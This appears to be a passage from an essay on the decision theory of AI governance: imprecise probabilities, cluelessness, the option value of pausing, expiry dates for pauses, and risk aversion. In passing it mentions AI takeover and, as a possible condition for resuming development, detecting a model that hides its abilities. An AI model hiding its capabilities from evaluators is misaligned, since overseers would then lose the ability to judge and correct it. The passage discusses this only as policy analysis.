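In the earlier example, the loss was 100 units from a catastrophe, 80 from a tyranny, and 1 from the ordinary burdens of governance. Suppose the evidence supports any estimate that governance lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4 to 6 percentage points and raises the probability of tyranny by 0 to 6.25 points. The most favorable estimates give governance a net value of 6 − 1 − 0 = +5, and the least favorable give 4 − 1 − 5 = −2.

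Many decision theorists think a rational person should assign one probability to each outcome and act on those probabilities. Others think a person should keep a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, when the evidence doesn't favour any single number. The expected-value rule then doesn't settle whether governance is better than the baseline, because it is better on some probabilities in the range and worse on others.

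Greaves compares three ways to extend the rule. A liberal version permits an option unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so here it permits both building the governance and not building it. A restrictive version permits an option only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so it forbids both. On the third version, there is no fact about which option is permissible. Greaves thinks this is the most promising explanation of why such choices feel uncomfortable.

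The liberal version is close to what philosophers call the maximality rule. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that this rule, together with the huge and obscure indirect effects of our actions, is in tension with many priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. *A note against the maximality rule* applies the rule to an AI pause. If the chance that a pause lowers existential risk is anywhere between 45% and 65%, the rule permits supporting the pause, opposing it or ignoring it. The note objects that the rule discards information, since most of the range is above 50% but the rule gives the same result as for even odds.

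This is a fair complaint, but someone who wants to use the middle of the range needs a reason to trust it more than the ends. *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that the rule permits a very wide variety of actions, and suggests that the problem is trying to judge acts by all their consequences for everyone.

Better design can sometimes settle the question even under the maximality rule. If drafters could show that their treaty would add less than 3.75 points to the risk of tyranny, its net value would be positive on every estimate in the example. But an improvement that only raised the range of net values from between −2 and +5 to between −1 and +6 would not change what the rule permits.

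### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, makes a more radical argument about what he calls unawareness. We can imagine many outcomes only in vague terms, such as "AI takes over", and there are others that nobody has imagined at all. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act on impartial grounds (counting everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live), we need reason to think that an ideal reasoner with our evidence would give it a higher expected value.
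2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any act, across the whole future, is that coarse.

He concludes that we aren't justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds. One of his reasons for the third premise is that people trying to do good on a large scale have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good project look bad. For example, someone who judged AI policy in 1990 would probably not have thought about the welfare of digital minds, and taking it into account could reverse their judgment.

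Opponents of governance can't use this argument to defend leaving AI companies alone, because the consequences of doing that are equally obscure. The argument also applies only to very far-reaching values, so it is much less of a problem for a legislator who wants to lower the risk that her constituents will die in the next twenty years than for one who wants to improve the next billion years. DiGiovanni says that rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide us.

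The simplest reply is that unknown good and bad consequences cancel out, as they do when someone helps an old lady cross the road. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the good or the bad consequences are greater is different from knowing that they are equal.

Another reply is that our guesses are probably at least slightly better than chance, since good forecasters have beaten chance on hard political questions. DiGiovanni answers that nobody has tested our guesses about the whole future. The forecasters' track record seems a reasonable basis for expecting to beat chance on questions such as whether a treaty would hold for ten years, because forecasters have answered similar questions before. It is a much weaker basis for expecting to beat chance on whether a civilisation that spreads through space will be happy.

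In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for critiques of the argument and received 76 essays. According to the competition's *Results*, Elliott Thornley won, who also wrote the cost-benefit study with Shulman. He argued that choosing at random can help. Suppose chip controls are worth 100 if dangerous AI will always need many chips and nothing otherwise, while limits on research are worth nothing in the first case and 100 in the second. Mild precautions are worth 10 in both cases. If we have no idea how likely each case is, neither chip controls nor research limits are better than the mild precautions on every estimate of those chances. But tossing a coin to choose between chip controls and research limits is worth 50 on average, whichever estimate is right, so choosing the mild precautions must be a mistake.

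This shows that even a clueless person can rule out some options, but many remain. One of the judges replied in the *Results* that an act can be best on one estimate and terrible on another. For example, continuing to work for a fairly responsible AI company might be best on one estimate, while leaving and campaigning for a pause might be better on another.

Magnus Vinding argues in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* that one act can be better than another to a degree. One formula he considers divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of half their widths. For governance worth between −2 and +5, compared with a baseline of 0, this gives 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. A score of 1 would mean that the lowest estimate was exactly zero. The score depends on where the range of reasonable estimates ends, which nobody knows exactly. If the lowest estimate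 were −6, the midpoint would fall from +1.5 to −0.5 and governance would look worse than the baseline.

The judges said the essays hadn't significantly changed their minds, and they withheld a prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that the replies fail, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges.

### Keeping the choice open

Some people who can't say how good the future will be still think we should avoid outcomes that end all later choice, such as extinction. People who are alive and free can discover and correct their mistakes. The value of keeping a choice open until we know more is called option value.

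Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100, and never building it is worth 0. Launching now is therefore worth 0 on average. Delaying reduces the value by 5, but people may learn in the meantime which kind of superintelligence they would get.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch now | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 100 | 0 |
| Delay, and learn the answer | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 | 45 |
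| The same, with a 30% chance that the delay becomes permanent | 0.7 × 50 − 5 | 30 |
| Delay, and get an answer that is right 80% of the time | 0.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 20 − 5 | 25 |
| Delay, and learn nothing | 0 − 5 | −5 |

Delaying is a good option here because people can launch if the news is good and refuse if it is bad. Even unreliable news helps, as long as it is right more than 55% of the time. If people would learn during the delay whether to launch, delaying is better than launching now unless the delay has more than a 90% chance of becoming permanent.

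These results depend heavily on the assumption of even odds. If superintelligence had a 90% chance of being good, launching now would be worth 80 and a delay that revealed the answer would be worth 85. A 30% chance of the delay becoming permanent would lower the delay's value to 58. For someone this optimistic, a delay is worthwhile only if the chance that it becomes permanent is below about 5.6%. Optimists therefore have good reason to ask how a pause would end before agreeing to one.

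### Whether people would learn and act on it

A delay will help answer some questions more than others. Engineers can test whether a method for controlling AI works on the models they have, though Bostrom expects the fastest progress only once they have built the system they are worried about. Philosophers have no comparable way to test whether an AI system feels anything, and they may still lack one after ten more years.

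DiGiovanni doubts that leaving hard questions to later generations avoids his argument, because any actual plan for doing so also has side effects, for instance on which values become permanent, and those effects could outweigh the benefit of what people learn. Vinding replies that much of the value of building up our ability to act comes from being able to respond to things we don't yet know about, so our unawareness is partly a reason to do it.

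Vinding's point seems right, and it favours avoiding extinction, since nobody can respond to anything after that. But it doesn't show that a particular treaty keeps more choices open than it closes, because the treaty's inspectorate could be captured and end free choice as thoroughly as a rogue AI could.

A delay also helps only if people act on what they learn. If a rival will launch regardless of the test results, the delay is worth −5 even if the tests are perfect. If bad results stop the launch only four times in five, a delay that reveals the answer is worth 50 − 10 − 5 = 35. This is another reason for states to prepare an agreement before the tests.

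Finally, a delay is reversible for humanity but not for the people who die during it.

### A pause that never ends

Officials might keep postponing a launch because of hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience in which people care much more about what happens immediately than slightly later. Bostrom compares such officials to someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water.

Suppose officials count anything that happens this year in full and anything later at half its value. A launch brings 20 units of danger at once and 30 units of benefit a year later. When officials consider launching next year, they count the benefit as 15 and the danger as 10, so they approve. When next year comes, the benefit still counts as 15 but the danger counts as 20, so they put the launch off for another year. They can repeat this indefinitely, each time sincerely intending to launch the following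 year.

Officials could also postpone a launch forever without being inconsistent. Suppose they are usually about 50 and healthy enough to wait twenty years for a safer launch. Twenty years later they are 70 and want to launch, but a new group of healthy 50-year-olds has replaced them and prefers to wait.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay if several developers could launch. The risk of this is greater when a single dominant power, or an international body with wide discretion, controls the timing. Strong governance therefore makes a pause more likely to hold, but also to outlast its purpose.

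Some temporary restrictions have been lifted, while others have lasted much longer than planned. In 1974, biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the following year they agreed on safety rules under which most could resume. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990. The ban is still in force, partly because lifting it takes a three-quarters majority and partly because many governments have come to oppose whaling altogether. Many people think that was a good result, but it shows that a pause adopted for one reason can continue for another.

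How long a pause must last to count as permanent depends on whose interests matter. An 80-year pause is practically permanent for someone who considers only people alive today, but short for someone who cares about the next billion years. Bans also become harder to maintain over long periods, because each generation has to enforce them again unless AI can do it for them. Someone who takes the long view should therefore worry more about a regime that could enforce a pause indefinitely than about a pause never ending.

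### Expiry dates and conditions for resuming

The most obvious safeguard against a pause lasting too long is an expiry date, after which the pause ends unless governments renew it. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of wanting to continue, independently of each other. The pause then has a 75% chance of ending if both must agree to renew it, but only a 25% chance if both must agree to lift it. The choice of default can therefore matter as much as the length of the pause. But a pause that ends easily may end too soon, so the right default depends on whether resuming early or waiting too long would be worse.

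An expiry date forces governments to decide again, but it doesn't ensure a good decision. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which was probably wise.

Governments could also state in advance what would allow development to resume, such as evidence that outside experts can detect a model hiding its abilities. This would make it harder for officials to keep inventing new reasons to wait. The conditions must be possible to meet, because requiring proof that a superintelligence could never cause harm would in effect be a permanent ban. A treaty could combine the two safeguards by ending the pause on a fixed date unless independent experts found that developers hadn't met the conditions.

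Some proposals lack both. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Someone who shares their estimate of the danger may find this acceptable, but for anyone less sure, such a treaty gives up much of the option value that makes a pause attractive.

### Where moral views agree

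If very different moral views support the same conclusion, we may not need to decide which view is right. Many of them give some reason to build governance that prevents AI catastrophe, but under some conditions each would imply that we shouldn't build it.

| What matters | Reason for governance | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alive today | It lowers their risk of being killed | A delay in which too many of them die |
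| Everyone who might ever live | It protects a long future | A tyranny that lasts as long as that future |
| Not endangering others without their consent | It stops companies from gambling with other people's lives | Enforcement that violates people's rights |
| Mainly the prevention of suffering | It can prevent conflict and cruelty | A surviving civilisation that spreads suffering |
| The interests of AI systems as well as humans | It can protect AI from mistreatment | Permanent control of conscious AI |

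This agreement has exceptions. People who think no happiness can make up for extreme suffering might see no benefit in preventing a painless extinction that left no AI behind. A total utilitarian who expects AI successors to live as well as humans would have no reason for governance except the interests of living people. Someone who rejects all state coercion of people who haven't harmed anyone would reject an inspectorate even if it worked. An impartial altruist who accepts DiGiovanni's argument would suspend judgement.

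The other views do agree, but much more on inspections and the ability to call a halt than on a halt of several decades. Their agreement also doesn't protect against factual mistakes, because they all rely on the same estimates of whether governance would work. If a treaty would in fact drive AI development into secret military programmes, nearly all of them would be wrong to support it.

We also can't settle the matter by counting views. Suppose someone is 90% confident in views on which governance is worth +1 and 10% confident in a view on which it is worth −20. The average is −1.1, which is negative only because of the view they think is unlikely. But there is no agreed way to compare units of value across moral views, so that average may mean very little.

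### Risk aversion

A risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. These include both extinction, which governance might prevent, and permanent tyranny, which it might lead to, so risk aversion does not clearly favour governance.

Suppose a cautious person counts the losses from both disasters double and leaves ordinary costs as they are. In the earlier example, the gain from a lower probability of catastrophe rises from 4 to 8, and the loss from tyranny rises from 80 to 160. The largest added risk of tyranny she can accept is then (8 − 1)/160, or about 4.4%, compared with 3.75% before. However much weight she gives the two disasters, this limit can't rise above 5%, just as when a vast future magnified both losses. If governance adds more than a 5% risk of tyranny, giving the disasters more weight makes it look worse.

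Risk aversion has a much larger effect on how much expense and delay a person should accept. If governance adds two percentage points to the risk of tyranny, an ordinary person should accept it only if the expense and delay total less than 2.4 units, while the cautious person should accept up to 4.8 units.

Counting bad results more heavily also makes a permanent pause look better. In the example with even odds, launching now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50 to someone who counts the bad result double. Never building superintelligence is still worth 0, so she should prefer a permanent ban to an immediate launch, unless she also counts losing the possible benefits of superintelligence as a disaster.

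The effect is different if she gives extra weight only to the worst outcome. She would accept a higher risk of tyranny to avoid extinction if she thinks extinction is worse than any tyranny, but only a lower risk if she thinks a tyranny full of tortured digital minds would be worse than extinction.

Some people are instead averse to making things worse by their own actions. A legislator who feels this way might vote against a treaty that has a 20% chance of backfiring, even if it lowers the overall probability of catastrophe. She would avoid responsibility for a failed treaty but leave her constituents in more danger.
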